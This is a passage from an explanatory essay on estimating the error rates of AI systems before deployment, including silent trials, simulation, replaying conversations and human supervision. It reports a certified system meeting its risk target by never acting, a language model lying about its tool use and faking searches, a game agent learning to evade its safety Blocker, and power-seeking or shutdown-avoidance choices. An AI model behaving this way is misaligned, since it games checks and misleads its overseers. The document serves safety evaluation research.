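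When the missing outcomes can't be recovered, the error rate can only be given as a range. Suppose the old robots refused 5% of requested trips, the ones requested during emergencies, and the new robots will accept them all. Even if every logged trip was error-free, the new error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5%, and 5% is 500 times the hospital's limit. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the average loss in the worst share of cases. It also calculates which missing outcomes would narrow the range most for the money spent on collecting them. In medicine, expert opinion sometimes has to stand in for the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. For patients whose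 outcome is unknown, it evaluates the model against experts' guesses of what would have happened. This is better than leaving those patients out, but it measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong in the same direction as the model.

### Systems that may decline to act

A supplier could also avoid the gaps by having the robots act only where the log supports the action and call a porter otherwise. Many AI systems have such a gate. They give each case a confidence score, act if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise hand the case to a person. The developer uses data with known outcomes to certify that errors stay below a limit.

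The limit can refer to two different quantities. Suppose a system acts on 10 of 100 cases and gets two of them wrong. Its error rate is 2% of all cases but 20% of the cases in which it acted. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, writes the relation as

$$R = A \times Q$$

where $R$ is the share of all cases with a harmful automated error, $A$ is the share in which the system acts, and $Q$ is the error rate when it does. A limit on $R$ alone is easy to meet. A system that never acts has $R = 0$, and a system that acts in 5% of cases and is wrong every time satisfies a limit of 5%. Li came across the first possibility in practice, when a program for sorting network-security alerts met its error target in one training run without handling a single alert (it didn't happen again in 20 further runs).

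Li's remedy is to certify a minimum for $A$ as well. If $R$ is at most 5% and the system acts in at least half of all cases, then at most 10% of its actions are wrong. Li also notes that a developer can lower $R$ by counting errors more leniently. For example, if the hospital counted a delivery as correct whenever it reached the right floor, the robots would seem to improve.

A good system may still fail to obtain a sensible certificate because there is too little data. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of the cases it acts on, and the developer wants to certify with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 10%. To have an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs 179 cases in which the system acted. Giving the same guarantee for each of 50 groups of patients at once requires 450 cases per group.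 If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, that rises to 13,407 cases per group, because a rate so close to the limit is hard to distinguish from one just above it. With less data, there may be no version of the gate that passes, even though the system is good enough.

The same thing happens with the robots at the hospital's much lower error rate. Suppose the hospital wants a separate guarantee for each of ten wards, with at most a 5% chance that any of the ten is wrong. Each ward then needs a bound at 99.5% confidence, which requires 53,000 clean trips. At 200 trips a day, all ten guarantees would take more than seven years, compared with 150 days for a single guarantee covering the whole hospital.

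A developer can merge groups until each has enough data. In simulations where Priye and colleagues knew the true error rates, the best grouping raised the share of cases under a certificate by an average of 0.157 compared with a simple method that gave each group similar amounts of data. When they estimated the error rates and chose the grouping from the same data, the gain fell to 0.005, because they tended to pick groupings that looked good by luck. Setting some data aside to choose between candidate groupings raised the gain to 0.060. Thomas and colleagues set aside their test data for a similar reason.

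Some methods need far less data but give a weaker guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) aims for a warning system for drivers or robots that misses at most 5% of dangerous situations. Suppose the developer has records of 20 dangerous situations, each with a danger score from a simulator, and sets the alarm to go off at or above the lowest of those scores. If the next dangerous situation is of the same kind as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 21, so the chance that it scores lowest and goes unnoticed is 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

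The rule of three requires 60 records to prove a 5% miss rate. The 4.8% figure needs only 20 because it is an average over all the sets of 20 records that the developer might have collected. The particular alarm the developer ends up with has a 36% chance of missing more than 5% of dangerous situations. Misses can also come in clusters, although Luo and colleagues found little clustering in two sets of driving data. They concede that their guarantee is more reassuring for an individual driver than for a company with a large fleet, and the hospital is in the same position as the company.

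The limit that a certificate refers to is also worth checking. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) certify a chain of three language models in which each model either answers or passes the question on. If any stage fails its check, the developer marks the chain "not certified" and uses a fallback chosen in advance. All three stages passed on three standard benchmarks, at a limit that allowed wrong answers to 45% of all questions. The method may well be sound, but a hospital could not accept that limit.

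### Silent trials in hospitals

Logs contain past data, often from another site, whereas a silent trial uses current inputs from the site where the system will be used. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists several other names for a silent trial, including "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial". *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and recorded-data evaluation as the two checks before a randomised trial, which is expensive.

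In a silent trial, the developer freezes the model, and the hospital feeds it the same data that the doctors receive, at the same time. The treating doctors don't see the predictions, which researchers later compare with the patients' outcomes. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* specifies that the outputs must neither enter the medical record nor influence any decision, and it expects an ethics board to review the study. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* plans a silent trial of a model that recommends heart drugs. Researchers would compare the predictions with the drugs' observed benefits and side effects and with changes of treatment. They would also record how often data arrive late or are missing, and how often patients are unlike any in the model's training data.

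Hiding the warnings from doctors reduces a distortion described earlier, in which a correct warning leads to treatment and then looks like a false alarm. Some distortion can remain, because doctors may still notice the danger themselves and prevent it.

*The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a silent trial can reveal. The researchers had developed a model to detect obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by blocked urine flow, in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. They found that the patients' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more independent sets of silent-trial data. Testing on new data was essential because a model adjusted to fit one set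 of live cases would be expected to do well on those cases. The trial also showed that patients knew little about how doctors would use the model in their care.

All three causes were ordinary, and a change of image format would have been easy to fix if anyone had known about it. But a developer who relied on the original test data would have seen a score of 0.90 and released a useless model.

Silent trials have no settled standard. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues (2026) note that silent trials have had less attention than algorithm development or formal clinical evaluation. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, the review included 75 studies out of 891 articles found, and these studies often reported AUROC but often neglected how people would use the system. A separate review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*,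 cites Tikhomirov and colleagues for the finding that researchers use inconsistent terms and have no formal guidance. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is writing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, told the trade magazine mivision that she would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

The preference for AUROC matters here because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how often it errs. Two models with the same AUROC can make very different numbers of errors once a hospital chooses the score at which doctors should act. To get an error rate from a silent trial, researchers have to fix that score beforehand, define an error and count the errors. If they later find out whether the model was right about every patient, they can apply the rule of three as they would in real operation, without putting patients at risk. If they find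 out only for the patients whom doctors chose to test, they face the selective-labels problem again.

### Shadow mode in cars

A diagnosis is right or wrong whether or not anyone acts on it, but the comparison is harder for a machine that moves. The hospital could mount the robots' sensors on the porters' trolleys and let the software plan every turn and stop. If the software would have turned left where the porter turned right, nobody knows whether turning left would have caused a collision. The porter's result is some evidence about the software where the two agree. Somebody has to judge each disagreement, and the software's choice may sometimes be the better one. The trial produces a new log with the porter as the old policy, so it has the same gaps as any other log.

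Carmakers call this arrangement shadow mode. The driving software runs in a car that a person is driving, works out what it would do, and records moments when the driver does something else. These moments are useful for training. A million privately owned cars driving 30 miles a day in shadow mode would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about nine days. But people would be driving those miles, so the rate of fatal crashes would reflect their driving rather than the software's.

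Calculating an error rate from disagreements requires knowing how many miles the software ran, how often it disagreed with the driver, and in what share of those disagreements independent reviewers judged that the software would have caused harm. Companies have published very little of this data, so outsiders can't use shadow mode as evidence about any particular car. Even complete figures would depend on reviewers' judgement of hypothetical crashes.

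### What happens after the system acts

Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. Suppose the robots' software steers 5 centimetres too far left every second. If it runs on a porter's trolley and makes a new plan each second, the error never exceeds 5 centimetres, because each plan starts from wherever the porter has steered. In a robot steered by the software, the same fault would add up to half a metre in ten seconds, which may be enough to hit a bed. A tester who looked only at the size of each disagreement would probably dismiss the fault.

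Recorded data do better on this point, because multiplying the weights along a whole trip accounts for the situations that earlier choices led to, as long as the old software sometimes made the same series of choices as the new software would. The drawback is that this method depends on the one-in-a-million match described above. Analysts can avoid that by weighting each decision separately, but they then judge the new software in situations that the old software created. Replaying past conversations through a new language model, as Williams and colleagues did, has a similar weakness, since another model produced the earlier turns.

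Neither method shows how people will change their habits. The nurses in the old log were used to robots that waited at nine out of ten blocked corridors. If the new robots always take the service lift, porters who use it may start to hold the doors for them or push in ahead of them. Reweighting can't show these changes, because even the logged detours took place among people who expected robots to wait. In a silent trial, people can't adapt to the software because they never see its output. The trial therefore can't show how much doctors would come to rely on a model's predictions, or how many of its errors they would catch and how many they would accept.

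*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how this combines with missing outcomes. A lender, for example, publishes a model for granting loans, and applicants adapt to it. The lender sees repayments only from applicants the model accepted. These data reflect both the applicants' reaction and the model's selection, so it is a mistake to retrain on them as if they represented all applicants. In the hospital, visitors with pushchairs might start avoiding the corridors the robots use. The robots' logs would then contain few pushchairs and few errors involving them, and nobody could tell from the logs what would happen if building work sent those visitors back.

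## Evidence from simulation and from extrapolating to rare failures

In a simulator, the robots' software makes its own decisions, so its errors can build up over a trip as they would in a real corridor, and simulated visitors can react to what it does. Nobody gets hurt, and 30,000 trips take far less than 150 days. But if dangerous situations come up only as often as they do in the hospital, almost all the computing time goes to trips where nothing dangerous happens.

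### Making dangerous situations more common

Testers can make dangerous situations more common in the simulator than in the world and correct for this afterwards. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that situation $x$ comes up in use, $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, and $e(x)$ the probability that the system makes a harmful error in it. Then

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_x P(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,e(x)$$

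The testers run $n$ simulated trips with situations drawn from $q$, weight each harmful error by $P(x)/q(x)$, add up the results and divide by $n$. The weights work like those on logged decisions, except that they correct for a change in the situations, and the software itself makes the decisions.

Suppose a visitor steps out in front of a robot on one trip in 1,000, and the robot hits the visitor in 5% of these cases. That makes one collision in 20,000 trips, so the supplier would need a million ordinary simulated trips to see about 50 collisions. If visitors step out on half the simulated trips, 2,000 trips are enough. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/2,000, which is again one in 20,000.

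The one-in-1,000 figure has to come from the real hospital. If visitors there step out twice as often as that, the collision rate doubles, and no number of simulated trips would reveal it.

Each of the 1,000 simulated trips on which nobody stepped out has a weight of about 2, so a single collision on one of them would raise the estimate to about one in 950. Even if none of them ends in a collision, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate for ordinary trips at 1 in 333. Reweighting therefore reduces the testing needed only for dangers that testers have made more common, and a danger that never comes up in the simulator adds nothing to the estimate.

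### The Michigan experiments on driverless cars

Traffic is harder to reweight, because every nearby driver makes a new choice several times a second and the weights multiply. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, kept the weights manageable by changing the traffic very little. Most simulated cars behaved like human drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network set the probability that the car posing the greatest danger would make a hostile move, such as cutting in. The network learned to choose these probabilities to minimize the variance of the final estimate.

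Dangerous moments were also scarce in the data for training this network. The researchers therefore deleted the harmless moments and joined up the rest, which is what "dense" refers to. In their basic experiment, this removed 99.8% of all time steps.

That experiment simulated a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, where the car under test crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic. Measuring such a rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million runs. With the hostile moves, the car crashed about once in 310 runs. After reweighting, 91,000 runs gave the same precision, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. On 25-kilometre trips, the speed-up was about 940 times.

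To check the result, Feng and colleagues ran the same simulator 234 million times without hostile moves. The crash rates, types of crash, their severity and the near misses all agreed within the precision of the test. This shows that the reweighting works, but not that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. The simulation also covered only other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left out factors such as weather.

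The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and had it react to virtual traffic. The tests reached the 30% margin after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs. The paper's largest claimed speed-up, a factor of about 100,000, comes from this comparison. The comparison rests on calculation because nobody could drive 20 million runs on a track.

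Several of the same researchers have since developed the method into a proposed safety test for independent assessors to use. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine it with a driving test based on set scenarios. In *Part II* (2026), they apply both to Autoware, an open-source driving system that they concede may not match commercial ones such as Waymo's.

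This time they also compared the simulator with real crash records. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016–2021, and the mix of crash types was similar. This is better evidence than the 2023 check, but it concerns people driving among other people, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It failed 8 of the 14 set scenarios, and in one of them it hit people crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases. Accelerated testing adds little for a system this bad, since 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have produced about 30 crashes. The method would be more valuable for a car that crashes about as often as people do.

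Unequal weights also reduce precision, which matters most when each trial is physical. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, a 2026 robotics paper, includes a real-robot experiment in which 50 reweighted trials were equivalent to only 12.44 equally weighted trials by effective sample size, a standard measure. The published intervals also leave out any error in the learned model that rates how critical each situation is. The same model selects situations for training and controls a safety gate inside the robot, so the training, the gate and the test could all miss a danger that the model does not capture.

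### Where simulators differ from the world

A robot simulator has to reproduce lighting, friction and slipping objects accurately. Programming this by hand is laborious, so some researchers train a neural network, called a world model, to generate video of what would happen after each action.

World models can predict average performance well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six robot policies over 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. Because this correlation is between six averages, it doesn't show how often the world model was right about a single session. The world model also received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policies weren't reacting to the simulated scenes.

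The errors tend to make robots look better than they are. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), tasks were easier in both world models tested than in reality, although the comparison used only five real runs per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models showed completed grasps where the grasp had failed. Its own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator instead of real robots. An error of seven points may be acceptable when a developer is choosing between robots that succeed half the time, but it is 700 times the hospital's limit of 0.01%.

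### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If the supplier can afford some real trials, it can use them to measure the simulator's error and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The supplier runs $N$ simulated trials with results $f_j$. It also runs $n$ real trials with results $y_i$ and repeats each of them in the simulator, with results $f_i$. The estimate is

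$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

For example, a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. It also succeeds in 80 of 100 real trials, and in 88 of those same trials when the supplier repeats them in the simulator. The simulator therefore overstates the success rate by eight percentage points, and subtracting this from 90% gives an estimate of 82%. This is higher than the 80% from the real trials alone because those 100 trials seem to have been slightly harder than average. The estimate is correct on average however inaccurate the simulator is, as long as the real trials are a random sample of the operating conditions.

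How precise it is depends on the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated results in the paired trials. With unlimited simulation, and with the simulated results scaled in the best way, the large-sample formula is

$$\text{width} = \text{width from real trials alone} \times \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The share of real trials saved is then $\rho^2$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Width of the interval, compared with real trials alone | Real trials saved |
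|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 25% |
| 0.72 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 81% |
| 0.995 | 10% | 99% |

A simulator doesn't help if its results are unrelated to real ones. Without the scaling, subtracting its results would only add noise to the estimate. If real and simulated results have the same variance, the unscaled version helps only when their correlation is above 0.5.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72 across 60 objects tested both ways. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16 and reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. This reduction is smaller than the table suggests, partly because their method doesn't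 scale the simulated results and has to give valid intervals even for small samples. More simulation would not have helped much. In another experiment, the gains levelled off within 5,000 simulated trials because uncertainty about the correction remained.

In that other experiment, the correlation also depended heavily on the choice of trials. With four starting positions, it was 0.59 and the method saved about 20% of the real trials. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. Much of the correlation apparently came from that position being difficult both in the simulator and in reality.

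Correlations between simulated and real results have been much higher for cars. *Sim2Val* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.995 for one measure of distance at intersections. Adding simulation to 138 real samples gave an interval as narrow as 807 real samples would have given alone. The match was probably this close partly because the simulator had reconstructed scenes from logs of the real drives. *Sim2Val* uses a related method, control variates, and Badithela and colleagues warn that its intervals can be too narrow when samples are small.

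A tester can observe grasping success or distance at an intersection in every trial. The savings in real trials for those outcomes don't carry over to the hospital's harmful errors. If the simulator fails to reproduce some real error, only the paired real trips can reveal it. Supporting a claim of one error in 10,000 trips would therefore still take 30,000 real trips without an error, however many simulated trips the supplier added. To use fewer real trips, the supplier would need separate evidence that the simulator doesn't miss harmful errors.

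### Extrapolating from a small set of queries

Developers of language models have a similar problem on a larger scale. They test on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas users send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the small number to the large one by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a yes or no for each query, because a model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times may still answer it the hundredth time.

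Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

and fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose $Q$ is $10^{-6}$ for one query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula has it shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase. For one query in 10,000, $Q$ would be about 0.2%, and for one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could thus see a danger coming even if the model had refused every request in the test.

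The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The researchers also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance that at least one answer would contain a specific harmful text, and those forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20.

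The method did better at forecasting how common especially dangerous queries are, where it was off by a factor of six or seven on average. A simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries was off by a factor of at least 2,000 on the same task. In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions with options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, and forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by only 0.05 on average.

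An error of a factor of 20 is tolerable in an early warning, but not in a figure that a regulator wants to compare with a limit. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. The later queries were always of the same kind as those in the test, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI avoids the need to invent representative queries by taking them from real use. Its researchers had written about testing models on real conversations in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues describe the method in full:

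1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another AI model label each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and look for new kinds.
4. Use the share of replies with each misbehaviour as the forecast.
5. After release, label the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

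They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Content on violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
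| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast described earlier that was off by a factor of 21 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have done a search. Most forecasts for this model and two earlier ones were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

Replaying conversations predicted GPT-5.4's misbehaviour about as well overall as assuming it would misbehave as often as the previous model. Replay gave the closer forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It was more useful when rates had changed, giving the closer forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Because the researchers had improved the procedure, they fixed the forecasts in this comparison after GPT-5.4's release,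 but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

Replayed conversations have an advantage over traditional tests because they look like real use. A model asked to tell tests from real use classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

Outsiders can also use the method, but less accurately. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, 100,000 WildChat conversations give a 95% chance of revealing a misbehaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%.

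Replaying conversations requires an earlier model that people already use, so it can help with each new version of a chatbot but not with the first system of its kind.

### Failures that nobody has met

All these methods start from situations people have recorded or programmed, so they may miss a kind of failure nobody has encountered. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Oversampling risky conversations and reweighting them could help. But if a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, the old conversations may never trigger the failure.

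The best reply is that a failure can be new even when the situation is familiar. For instance, simulated tests by Liu and colleagues revealed a previously unknown fault that made Autoware stop unexpectedly in some roundabouts, which are a familiar situation. The developers fixed the fault once told about it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that replaying older conversations would have revealed it before release. This is only one case, and the misbehaviour was fairly common, but it shows that replaying familiar situations can reveal behaviour not seen before.

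The reply doesn't cover situations missing from the simulator, such as a fire door closing on a robot, but the supplier can estimate how often they come up. If reviewers find none in 30,000 recorded trips by porters, at most about one trip in 10,000 contains one. Even if the robots failed every time, these situations would add no more than that to the error rate. This is still the hospital's entire allowance, so the supplier would need 60,000 porters' trips with none to keep the possible addition to half of it. But porters' trips can't include situations that arise only because the robots are there, like the nurses cutting in closer once they have learned that the robots always stop.

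## Evidence from real-world tests under human supervision

In a supervised test, the robots deliver medicines in the real hospital and learn from it, while a person watches and steps in before an error does harm. Nurses and visitors respond to the robots' real behavior, so these tests show changes in people's habits that logs, silent trials and simulators miss. The tests also expose people to a system whose error rate nobody knows yet, and the danger depends largely on the supervisor.

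### What the supervisor contributes

Let $e$ be the system's error rate and $c$ the share of its errors that the supervisor catches in time. Then

$$\text{harm rate} = e\,(1-c)$$

The table shows some values for the hospital, which accepts at most one harmful error in 10,000 trips.

| Robots' error rate | Share the supervisor catches | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
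| 1 in 5,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 40% | 1 in 8,300 |

Robots with ten times the acceptable error rate can still meet the limit if the supervisor catches 95% of their errors. But if the supervisor catches only 90%, the harm doubles, just as it would if the robots made twice as many errors.

The supervisor may also catch a smaller share of errors as the robots improve. At 200 trips a day, robots that err once in 1,000 trips make an error about every five days. If retraining cuts the error rate to a fifth, errors come about every 25 days, and a person who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks may stop looking. If the share caught then falls to 40%, harm is more than twice as common as before the retraining.

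The share of errors that a supervisor catches can fall even if the supervisor stays alert. A hospital porter can easily stop a robot that is rolling towards the wrong ward, but not one that swerves into somebody's legs from a foot away. Retraining on the supervisor's corrections mostly removes the kind of error the supervisor was already catching, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be too sudden for anyone to stop.

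The hospital therefore has to measure $c$ as well as $e$. It could stage harmless errors, such as sending a robot to the wrong ward, and check whether the supervisor notices. By the rule of three, catching all 60 of 60 staged errors would show with 95% confidence that the supervisor catches at least 95% of errors of that kind. With one staged error a day, the test would take two months, but a supervisor who meets an error every day is probably more alert than one who meets one every 25 days. With one staged error every 25 days, the test would take four years.

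A clean supervised record is weaker evidence of the robots' safety than it seems. If 30,000 supervised trips pass without harm, the bound of one harm in 10,000 trips applies to the robots and the supervisor together. If the supervisor catches 95% of errors, the robots alone could still err as often as once in 500 trips, which would be the harm rate without the supervisor.

The formula also depends on someone watching from the start. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported tests in which AI agents acted on real outside systems, so agents can begin acting in the real world before anyone decides to test them there.

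### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with one operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

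| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
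| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

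Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would only slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

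The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

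Because both kinds of emergency braking were restricted, avoiding such a crash depended almost entirely on the operator. She had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the console. If dangerous errors came at random moments and needed an immediate response, she could have caught at most about two thirds of them.

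Nothing in the operator's record had suggested a problem. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, never been disciplined, and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, it had found 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year. Regular checks of the recordings would have given Uber some measure of its operators' attention before a crash.

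Until the autumn of 2017, Uber sent two people out in each car. The second person mainly recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber dropped that position after a tablet made the recording easier. If two people each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both, so removing one person makes harm ten times as common. The real effect was probably smaller, because the second person had other work and each may have relied on the other to watch the road.

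The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Its recommendations were:

- that the federal road safety agency require a safety report, until then voluntary, from every company testing such cars on public roads, and check that the company has adequate safeguards, including monitoring of its operators;
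- that Arizona require companies to apply for permission with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the applications;
- that the association of state vehicle authorities encourage other states to do the same;
- that Uber finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

Uber had already resumed testing in December 2018, with two people in each car, real-time monitoring of their attention and a top speed of 25 mph. It had also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

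### Training software to take over the watching

Since people get distracted, developers might prefer to have software do the supervising. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games, with a game-playing program that learned by trial and error. Their method has three steps:

1. A person watches every move the program proposes. If a move would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the program receives a penalty.
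2. The researchers use the record of blocked and permitted moves to train a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person and keeps watching while the program goes on learning.

Dying in a video game harms nobody, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent, and slowed the games down so that a person could keep up.

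A person supervised for about four and a half hours, and the Blocker then supervised for 12 to 24 hours. Without supervision, the program caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that rate would still mean 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

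An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed in a more worrying way. Dying at the right moment let the program replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it. The Blocker probably failed there because the position looked unlike its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut deaths by a factor of 20. A test of the earlier Blocker that ended at 10 million frames would have made it look far better than it was.

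The experiment also shows why a system that keeps learning may need permanent supervision. Saunders and colleagues compared their method with one that penalised catastrophic moves without blocking them, and programs trained that way never stopped making them. In Pong, a program that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophic move about 12 times per 1,000 games while it was learning. The rate fell to three with learning switched off, and to zero with random choices switched off as well. The researchers attribute the continued errors to "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites what was learned earlier. A hospital whose robots learn continuously therefore couldn't dismiss the supervisor just because the robots had behaved well for a few months.

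Human labour is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend watching as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

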